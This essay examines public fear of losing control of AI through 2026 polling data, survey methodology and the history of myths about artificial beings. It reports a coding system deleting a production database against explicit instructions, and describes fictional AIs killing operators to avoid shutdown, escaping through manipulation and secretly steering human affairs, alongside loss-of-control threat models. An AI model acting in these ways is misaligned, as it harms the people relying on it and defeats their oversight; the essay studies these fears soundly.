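# Public attitudes to losing control of AI: fear, myth, evidence and communication

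## What the fear of losing control of AI is, and how it is studied

The fear of losing control of artificial intelligence is the fear that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who will be unable to correct or stop them. In its strongest form, it is a fear for the survival of humanity. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, raised the possibility of losing control in the mid-twentieth century. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

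Few of them seem to act on this concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports another 2026 poll, in which only 6 per cent of registered voters put AI among their top two issues. *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S* (Richter, 2026) describes a consumer survey in which 28 per cent of respondents were not convinced that AI is as good as people say. Thinking that present AI is overrated doesn't strictly conflict with thinking that future AI might end humanity, though it is odd to hold both views. How puzzling these results are depends on what each question measured, and first of all on what people mean by control.

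### What counts as losing control

Specialists do not agree on what "loss of control" of AI means. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses a broader definition, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, which leaves open whether anyone can regain control.

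Whether a real incident counts as a loss of control can depend on the definition used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the *Safety Report*'s, because people regained control easily. The ordinary fear is of a system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that people cannot correct or stop, and this incident involved only the first of these.

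Not every loss of control ends in catastrophe. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They graded these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Four ended in human extinction. The others included power cuts, a cyberattack and engineered pandemics. Existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, is only the extreme end of this range.

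People often confuse loss of control with three other problems. One is misuse, as when a swindler has a chatbot write a message in which a supposed grandson begs for money. The chatbot is doing exactly what its user wants. Another is error, as when an airline's chatbot tells bereaved passengers about a reduced fare that does not exist. The airline can quickly switch the chatbot off. The third is handing over decisions by choice, as when someone habitually asks a chatbot instead of thinking a question through. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey in which 39 per cent of users said they had grown dependent in this way. Bengio and colleagues call the society-wide version "passive" loss of control and treat it separately from the "active" kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control.

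The different kinds of loss of control overlap. Bengio and colleagues argue that for an active loss of control, a system must have the capability to undermine control and a tendency to use it, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. People choose that deployment, often because it is convenient. Stix and colleagues add that an ordinary malfunction, with no hostile goal behind it, could start a loss of control if the system already had enough access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, through AI's influence on many social and economic decisions. Most people probably imagine a sudden revolt instead.

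These distinctions matter when reading surveys, because respondents supply their own meaning of "control". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want their government to make sure AI stays under human control. Some of them may be thinking of a runaway machine, and others of an unaccountable company. The survey behind *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) included a question on a different subject, how much control people have over AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac's pollsters separated two of the meanings by asking whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about harm done by autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. More people chose humans using AI.

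### Risk, and the feeling of risk

A risk has two components, the probability that something bad happens and the severity of the harm if it does. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability × severity

By this calculation, a 1 per cent chance of an event that kills eight billion people counts as much as the certain death of 80 million. A person can therefore consistently think a disaster very unlikely and still regard it as one of the gravest risks there is. But the result is only as reliable as the probability used. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent rather than 10 per cent, the result shrinks a hundredfold, and there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate the chance. Bengio and colleagues explain that experts differ widely on the likelihood because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave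 and where people will deploy them. Even a careful estimate is a judgement, though one with premises that others can dispute.

Risk perception, meaning how likely and how bad people feel a danger to be, can be strong when the estimated risk is low and weak when it is high. In 2023, for example, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults about a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that a majority supported the statement, yet about two thirds worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. The most common estimate was around 1 per cent, the median 15 per cent and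 the mean 26 per cent, according to *AI surveys*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the research.

All three numbers summarise the same set of answers, so anyone who quotes a single "public estimate" has chosen one of them. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with how little respondents said they worried. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 15 per cent chance of collapsing would worry more than "a little". Either many respondents did not hold their estimates very firmly, or their worry did not follow from those estimates, and probably both are true.

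### Myth, without the sneer

Media scholars use "technological myth" to mean a shared story that gives a technology its meaning. Such a story may turn out to be true, whereas in everyday speech calling a fear a myth means calling it false. *Imagining the thinking machine*, by Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, quotes the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". A living myth is one that people still repeat and act on. The idea of the thinking machine is one example. *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) traces it through a series of failures and revivals since the 1950s.

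Experts as well as the public have contributed to myths about AI. Natale and Ballatore closely read about 200 articles published in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975, and found that AI researchers were among the people who built the myth. They also apply the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, which holds that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of cause. If a man fears AI because of a film he saw at twelve, we know where he got the fear but not whether he is right. The same applies to his neighbour, whose calm rests on another story, that every earlier panic about machines came to nothing.

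One person's view of AI can combine myth and reasoning. Someone may picture a robot with red eyes on hearing "rogue AI" and also argue that companies are giving AI agents access to important systems faster than anybody can test them. The dread may come from the picture, but whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on it.

People who are not afraid of AI can also mix relevant reasons with ideas from fiction. Among people who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, about 5 per cent explained that AI was not capable of harm because it lacked sentience, sophistication or autonomy. Sophistication and autonomy directly affect the danger, but the concern with sentience seems to come more from stories in which a machine becomes conscious and then rebels. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of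 control only by a system's observable behaviour, without assuming anything about whether it is conscious.

### What the studies measure

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into action. In a database of 189 public opinion studies on AI, 88 per cent of the questions dealt with what people know or believe, 7 per cent with behaviour and only 4 per cent with emotion, so these studies offer little evidence about fear itself.

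Five measures come up again and again, and much confusion comes from treating one as a stand-in for another.

Concern is the easiest attitude to ask about, but the answers are the hardest to interpret. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent can honestly answer "very", because extinction would be so bad. A high level of concern therefore does not show that people expect the disaster. To find that out, researchers need to ask how likely people think it is, either as a number, as Rethink Priorities did, or in words such as "likely", which different people use for quite different odds.

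Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks about or wants acted on. Measures of it depend heavily on the question format. Jain's figure covers only voters' top two issues, so it leaves out a subject that matters to someone but comes third. AP-NORC's *2026*, a study of Americans' priorities for that year, let people name up to five issues in their own words. An open question like this picks up what is already on someone's mind, while a question that mentions AI prompts them to think about it.

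Dreksler and colleagues use "trust" to mean confidence in another party's reliability, integrity or competence. A person may think the head of an AI company is highly competent but has no integrity, and a single question about trust in company leaders, such as Quinnipiac's, cannot show which quality a respondent doubts. It also matters whom the question is about, since a person may trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the firm that sells it or the government that is supposed to regulate it.

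The last element is willingness to act, such as by writing to a representative, changing a vote, joining a campaign or accepting a higher price. Agreement is a poor predictor of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of existential risk will not build the public movement the paper advocates, despite campaigners' efforts to spread the message.

Separating these measures resolves much of the opening puzzle. A person can, without contradiction, put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, find that alarming when asked, distrust AI companies and vote on the cost of living. It is harder to explain why a quarter of voters in Jain's poll called extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. This is plausible, but a poll of this kind cannot show whether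 it is correct.

### Polls and experiments

A good poll shows how many people in a population would give a certain answer to a certain question at a certain time. To do that, it first needs a sample that represents the population. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and included only those with probability samples, in which pollsters choose at random whom to invite. Polls that anyone can sign up for may be badly wrong. Roser cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas the Pew Research Center found 3 per cent on a probability-based panel.

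Question wording also affects the results. When Pew offered a middle answer between concern and excitement about AI, 37 per cent chose it, and the share with a positive view was smaller than in surveys without one. Roser deals with this by looking for a finding that holds across different wordings, and found that more people were negative than positive in all five surveys. This approach is sensible, though it suits broad conclusions better than exact percentages.

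A poll alone cannot show why people answer as they do. If heavy users of AI are less afraid of it than non-users, familiarity may have calmed them, calmer people may have started using AI sooner, or young people may be both less afraid and more likely to use it. Repeating the poll after a frightening news story does not help much, because other events that month may also have affected the answers.

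A survey experiment gets round this problem by randomly giving some respondents one text and others a different text or none, then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads the young, the anxious and the well informed roughly evenly between the groups, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. In an invented example, 1,000 people read a warning about AI and 1,000 read something neutral, and 46 per cent of the first group then favour regulation, against 40 per cent of the second. The estimated effect is six percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly four.

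An experiment can show cause only for the factors that researchers assign at random. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked through a task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Experimenters can assign the effort, so the first result can support a claim about cause. Participants already hold their attitudes when they arrive, so the second result, like a poll, shows only a correlation.

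Experiments have limits too. Most test a short text and record people's responses minutes later, so researchers learn little about whether the effect lasts a month, or how people react to a warning when they also see many rebuttals. Participants are often volunteers, who may react more or less strongly than the general public. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to grow up with or without films about killer robots.

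## What surveys find about fear, indifference and priorities

Four American polling organisations asked the public about AI between mid-September and mid-October 2026, soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. All four found widespread concern, but how widespread it was and what people were concerned about depended a good deal on the question asked.

### The autumn 2026 polls

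Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. Nearly half of the 73 per cent in the headline were therefore only "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen, which is a mild position.

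The question also covers more than loss of control. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could reasonably answer "very concerned" without expecting any machine to disobey its owners. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, comes closer to measuring fear of losing control. It found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

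Other polls found a similar wish for caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace about right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Quinnipiac polled people on the same days and offered them four courses that American AI companies might take. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In total, 77 per cent favoured stopping or slowing, compared with the 64 per cent in the AP-NORC poll who thought development too fast. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps some people find today's pace tolerable but still choose caution when a poll offers it as an option.

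Pew ran the largest survey, questioning 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October. Park reports that a larger share worried that AI was moving too fast, and that views of AI's future effect on the environment and on schools became much more negative, with young adults driving the change on both. Neither subject has much to do with losing control of AI, and a general measure of mood does not distinguish fear of losing control from other reasons for turning against AI.

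Even the best of these samples has a weakness that the margin of error does not measure. *Methodology* (Park, 2026) gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points for Pew's October survey, and 88 per cent of the panel members whom Pew invited took part. However, most people never join the panel, and some who join later leave, so the overall response rate is 3 per cent. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population, but it cannot weight for traits that nobody has measured, such as willingness to tell strangers what one thinks. This probably matters little for a gap as wide as 64 to 8, but it is a reason not to make much of a difference of two or three points.

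### What people want humans to control

The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people were about as likely to want workers protected. Most also gave high importance to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. So respondents did not simply approve of every goal on the list, and human control ranked at or near the top.

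*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. People were generally open to AI taking on administrative and medical tasks, but they largely did not want it to work without human oversight. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable.

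In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 per cent wanted both AI and a human to provide the information, 14 per cent wanted the human alone and only 3 per cent the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. But the respondents may simply have been sensible, since two readers may catch different mistakes, and wanting both does not mean wanting the human to overrule the AI.

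On either reading, people want a person involved even when the machine is working well, so their wish for human control does not depend on imagining an AI revolt. The eight in ten therefore probably support oversight in general, from hospitals to data centres.

### Asked alone, as a choice and as a ranking

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. When asked to choose whether human misuse or autonomous agents worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. Two per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion. An editor could truthfully write either that three in four Americans fear for human survival or that only one in three worries most about AI acting by itself, though the two headlines seem to contradict each other.

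Many of the same people gave both headline answers. Seventy-three per cent of adults were concerned about survival and 52 per cent were more worried about human misuse, so at least 25 per cent (73 + 52 − 100) were both. Even someone terrified of both has to pick one in a forced choice, so the result shows which worry is larger but not how large either is.

AI falls much further down the list when voters consider it alongside other political issues. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted between 8 and 12 October and described by EconoTimes, 85 per cent named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84 per cent the cost of living, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's list, and *Economy Ranks as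 Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found the economy first among voters of both parties. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), when voters had to name the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

How low AI ranks depends on how many issues people can choose. In Jain's poll from late May and early June, which let registered voters choose two issues, 6 per cent chose AI. In AP-NORC's October poll, which let adults name more, 35 per cent named AI as one of the most important issues. Because the polls differed in whom they questioned and how many answers they allowed, they don't show whether the share prioritising AI rose over the summer. It could have stayed the same or even fallen. AI ranked well behind the cost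 of living in both polls.

According to Jain's figures, 27 per cent of the 3,008 voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 25 per cent said so without putting AI in their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent of all voters, then, both expected extinction and gave AI priority, which is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 gave AI priority, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Rounding makes both shares rough, but they are close enough to suggest that voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than others to call AI a leading issue. Most of the voters who did give AI priority probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

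Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This shows which way voters lean on AI if it comes up, but not that AI would outweigh anything else a candidate stands for. Voters were also less likely to have a view on which party would handle AI better than on the six other issues in the poll. Sixteen per cent gave no opinion on AI, compared with between 4 and 6 per cent on each of the others.

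The list of answers a poll offers can also decide how the parties compare on AI. Quinnipiac's voters favoured the Democrats by 42 per cent to 29, and 13 per cent volunteered that there was no difference. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Quinnipiac interviewed voters and AP-NORC all adults, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a party strategist would conclude from the first poll alone that the Democrats had a 13-point lead, and from the second alone that neither party had won the public over.

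### What has changed since 2021

Comparing different questions over time is risky, so the best evidence of a trend comes from questions that pollsters repeat. Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the whole series, in percentages of American adults:

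| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally both | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 14 points, mostly because fewer people chose the middle answer. Concern has stayed within two points since then, although AI systems improved enormously over those three years and far more people began to use them. The results give little support to the claim that Americans grow more frightened of AI every year, or to the expectation that familiarity would calm them.

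The series has two limits. First, Roser points out that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and said "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". This difference probably matters little, since the 2021 and 2022 answers are almost identical, and Pew treats the results as one trend. Second, Pew asked the question in June 2026, before that summer's incidents and warnings.

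The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In 2025, 44 per cent of 1,562 adults expected more harm, 38 per cent expected more good, and 18 per cent had no opinion. In 2026, the figures were 55, 34 and 11 per cent. The 11-point rise in expected harm matches a seven-point fall in the share with no opinion and a four-point fall in the share expecting more good. More people seem to have formed an opinion than changed one, though each poll surveyed different people and so cannot track individuals.

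Opinion then changed little. In September 2026, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent expected more good, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". Leaders of AI companies had meanwhile asked for a slowdown, and talk of rogue agents was in the news, yet the answers matched March's to within the margin of error. The warnings may still have had an effect, since people could have begun to worry about AI's long-term danger without expecting more damage to their daily lives. Quinnipiac's March release contains no question about survival, so it cannot be used to tell whether September's 73 per cent was a change.

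Answers to other repeated questions did shift. The changes so far concern jobs and data centres, which people can picture in their own town. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Among people in work, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent, after hardly changing between 2023 and 2025. Opposition to building an AI data centre in the respondent's own community grew from 65 per cent in March to 72 per cent in September, while the balance of expected good and harm did not change. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

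### Differences between groups and countries

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. In Pew's June survey, according to Roser, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a seven-point gap. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on pace, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying "too fast". In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about AI, but including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 per cent, so the parties differ mainly in intensity. Labow reports similar shares in both parties on keeping AI under human control.

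One possible reason for the wide gap on pace is that "too fast" sounds like a call to slow AI down, which President Trump has opposed, whereas everyone can favour human control without saying who should exercise it. This cannot be confirmed from the polls, but they do show that concern about AI was not limited to one party in autumn 2026.

Women are more worried than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44 per cent of women were very concerned and 87 per cent were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 32 and 73 per cent of men. The year before, men expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives by 46 per cent to 37, while women expected more harm than good by 51 to 30.

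Income divides people more over whether AI will benefit them than over whether it concerns them. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 60 per cent of people in households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, against 26 per cent of those in households earning under $50,000. A year later, 76 per cent of the highest earners and 79 per cent of the lowest said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

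Polls find young adults about as concerned about AI as older people, or more so. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to express concern, according to Fortune. Quinnipiac found almost no difference between generations in general concern (78 per cent for Generation Z, born from 1997 on, and 82 per cent for baby boomers) but a large one on work. Eighty-one per cent of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57 per cent of the oldest generation, most of whom have retired. Park also found that concern among young adults was still rising. They are a small enough share of the population that their views can change considerably without changing the national figure much.

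In Quinnipiac's poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were both more concerned and more excited about it than those who said they knew hardly anything. Half were very concerned, against 31 per cent, and 44 per cent were excited, against 12 per cent. Dreksler and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in earlier research, where people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about particular risks. The poll relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and some surely overrate it, but the figures do not fit the idea that fear of AI comes simply from ignorance.

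Almost all the findings so far concern the United States. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and they warn against applying Western findings elsewhere. The Global South is "starkly underrepresented" in the survey research they reviewed. The Chinese result shows that American attitudes to AI are not universal, but it is weaker evidence of how people in China view loss of control. A person in Shanghai may be optimistic about what AI will do for the economy and still have firm views about who should be able to switch it off.

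### Whether the concern is cheap agreement

A sceptic can object that these findings measure politeness. When an interviewer mentions a threat to human survival, it is easy to say that one is concerned, and saying "not at all" might even feel irresponsible.

Some of the evidence supports scepticism about survey answers. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin survey, found that most Americans agreed with both negative and positive statements about using AI in science and technology. Nearly 70 per cent agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52 per cent that it would have valuable ones. Fifty-nine per cent thought it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 66 per cent thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. These answers don't strictly contradict one another, since a powerful technology can do all four, but some respondents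 were probably just inclined to agree with any statement they were shown.

The extreme wording of the survival question also seems to have put few people off. A comparison of how many people chose "very concerned" in different Quinnipiac polls gives an idea of how closely they attend to what they are asked:

| Worry | Date | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information | April 2025 | 63% |
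| AI weakening the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves | April 2025 | 54% |
| AI in general | March 2026 | 38% |
| Future AI threatening human survival | September 2026 | 38% |
| AI making one's own job obsolete (people in work) | March 2026 | 10% |

The identical figures for concern about AI in general and concern about human survival are suspicious. General concern should be more common than concern about extinction alone, because it can also come from worries about jobs, fakes, schools and much else. Many respondents may have heard both questions as "how do you feel about AI?" Alternatively, fear for human survival may have risen in the six months between the polls.

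The rest of the table is evidence against the sceptic's view that people say "very concerned" to anything alarming, because the share who said so ranges from 10 to 63 per cent. In the March poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to shrink the job market, yet almost half of those in work were not concerned at all about their own job. These workers were willing to reject a worry that an interviewer raised. But it was the most personal worry, which suggests that much of the concern is about society rather than people's own lives.

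Questions without an alarming premise produce negative answers too. Pew's question gives concern and excitement equal weight and offers a middle option, yet concern leads excitement by 52 per cent to 9. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years and 17 per cent expected a positive one. Negative answers are less intense under neutral wording. In an Ipsos survey from October that Roser cites, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society, less than half the share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival.

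A better test would be whether people would give something up for their views. Quinnipiac came close when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent said yes. But the slowdown would mainly burden the companies. Opposing a local data centre does involve a sacrifice, since a town may give up jobs and tax revenue, but it is weak evidence of fear of losing control. In a March poll that gave opponents three possible reasons, they mostly picked electricity costs and water use, but the list did not include the danger of the AI itself.

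The sceptic is therefore about half right. Unease about AI is real, because it persists when questions are worded neutrally and appears in both parties and at every income level. Fear for human survival is much less well established. The 73 per cent includes people with a considered worry, people with a vague dislike of AI and people who were being agreeable, and no poll so far has separated them.

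People who give AI a low priority aren't necessarily indifferent to it, either. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota quoted by Fortune, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which he said robots "came back and killed everybody", and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One man's remark can't show how common that feeling is, but helplessness is another reason someone very concerned about AI might still vote on other issues, such as fuel prices.

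## Myths and stories about thinking machines

Ron Theusch brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about self-driving trucks. The film is a modern version of an old story in which people make something that turns on them. Many people who fear AI picture it through that story, while many others dismiss the fear because they recognise the plot.

### The creation that turns on its maker

The oldest artificial beings in Western literature do as they are told. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, begin with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help him in his forge. Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic written about five centuries later, guards Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper that applies anthropology to AI, treats Talos and Pandora as the source of the idea that an artificial being will either obey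 its creators or turn against them. But neither turns against its creators. Talos never attacks the island it guards, and Pandora, whom the gods make to punish mankind, does what Zeus intended.

In several later tales, people attack the machine. Medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have bronze heads that could answer any question, and Cave and Dihal note that these stories end with the head's destruction, sometimes by people who mistrust it. In another tale, which spread after the philosopher René Descartes died in 1650, he sails to Sweden with a clockwork copy of his dead daughter. The sailors force open its trunk, it sits up, and they throw it overboard, although it has done nothing to them.

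The legend of the golem, a clay figure that a Jewish holy man brings to life with sacred words, adds the problem of shutting a creation down. *Dreaming Simulacra* mentions the best-known version, in which Rabbi Loew of Prague writes a holy name on the forehead of his clay protector. In a Polish version that Jacob Grimm retold in 1808, the golem grows every day, and its owner can stop it only by rubbing out a letter on its forehead. One owner waits until he can no longer reach the letter. He orders the golem to pull off his boots so that it has to bend down, then rubs out the letter, but the clay collapses on him and kills him. The golem bears him no ill will and obeys to the end, and he dies because he waited too long to stop it.

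Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gives the creature a grievance against its maker. Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature as soon as it opens its eyes, and it begins to kill the people he loves only after everyone it meets has rejected it. Shelley also introduces the fear that such creatures would multiply. Victor agrees to make the creature a companion, then tears the second body apart because he imagines the pair having children who would threaten humanity.

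Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", sets the story in a factory instead of a laboratory. A company sells artificial workers so cheaply that nobody can afford to do without them, governments buy them as soldiers, and a well-meaning scientist makes some of them more like people. The robots then kill every human except one. Čapek added commercial pressure and extinction to the story, and his version is the closest of the older ones to the present argument about AI. Cave and Dihal call rebellion the most potent of all our AI fears, retold whenever the technology changes.

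Film-makers then gave the machine new motives and new powers. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because it regards them as a danger to the mission. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, the military hands its weapons to a defence network called Skynet, which becomes self-aware and fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, escapes by winning a young programmer's sympathy.

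Most of these films leave out how the machine came to have so much power and who gave it. The historian Jill Lepore is interested in that gap, according to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. The gap matters for judging the real risk because Bengio and colleagues make deployment one of the conditions for an active loss of control. HAL, for example, could control the doors only because someone had connected it to them. Of the stories here, only *R.U.R.* spends much time on why people would give machines such power.

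### The Frankenstein complex

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of this plot by the 1940s. He used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that robots will turn on their makers, and he expected people who had it to reject robots, however useful. In an essay from the 1970s, he called machinery out of control the simplest and most obvious fear, and said that a machine becomes more frightening as people have less control over it.

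Asimov objected to the plot on engineering grounds. People put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, he argued, so they would build safeguards into robots too. The robots in his stories follow Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

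Asimov's plots are less reassuring than his objection. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), managers who find the first law inconvenient weaken it in a few robots. An irritated engineer tells one of them to get lost, and it hides among dozens of identical machines. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people lose control even though the safeguard works as designed. The computers that run the world economy start secretly steering human affairs because they calculate that this is the best way to keep humanity from harm.

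The Frankenstein complex has predicted behaviour poorly. Far more Americans have begun to use AI since 2023, yet their concern about it has hardly changed, so people can evidently fear AI and still use it. Calling the fear a "complex" also treats it as a symptom before anyone has checked whether the danger is real. Asimov at least offered a reason to think it wasn't, and others can dispute that reason.

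### Hopes that are myths too

People have told stories about what thinking machines will do for them for as long as they have told frightening ones. Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | What people hope for | Matching fear | What people fear |
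|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer lives | Inhumanity | Losing one's identity |
| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Becoming redundant |
| Gratification | AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation | People no longer needing each other |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | AI that turns against us |

In each pair, the machine fulfils the hope if people control it and brings about the fear if they don't. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), ease turns into obsolescence without any robot breaking a rule. The robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do it so thoroughly that they no longer let people drive, cook or use tools.

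The fear of losing control of AI, as most people imagine it, belongs in the last row. The pairing explains why this fear is so hard to shake off, since the qualities people want in a machine also make it threatening. Cave and Dihal describe the underlying wish as one for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and a servant cleverer than its master is hard to control. Their categories describe the content of the stories but don't measure how many readers believe them.

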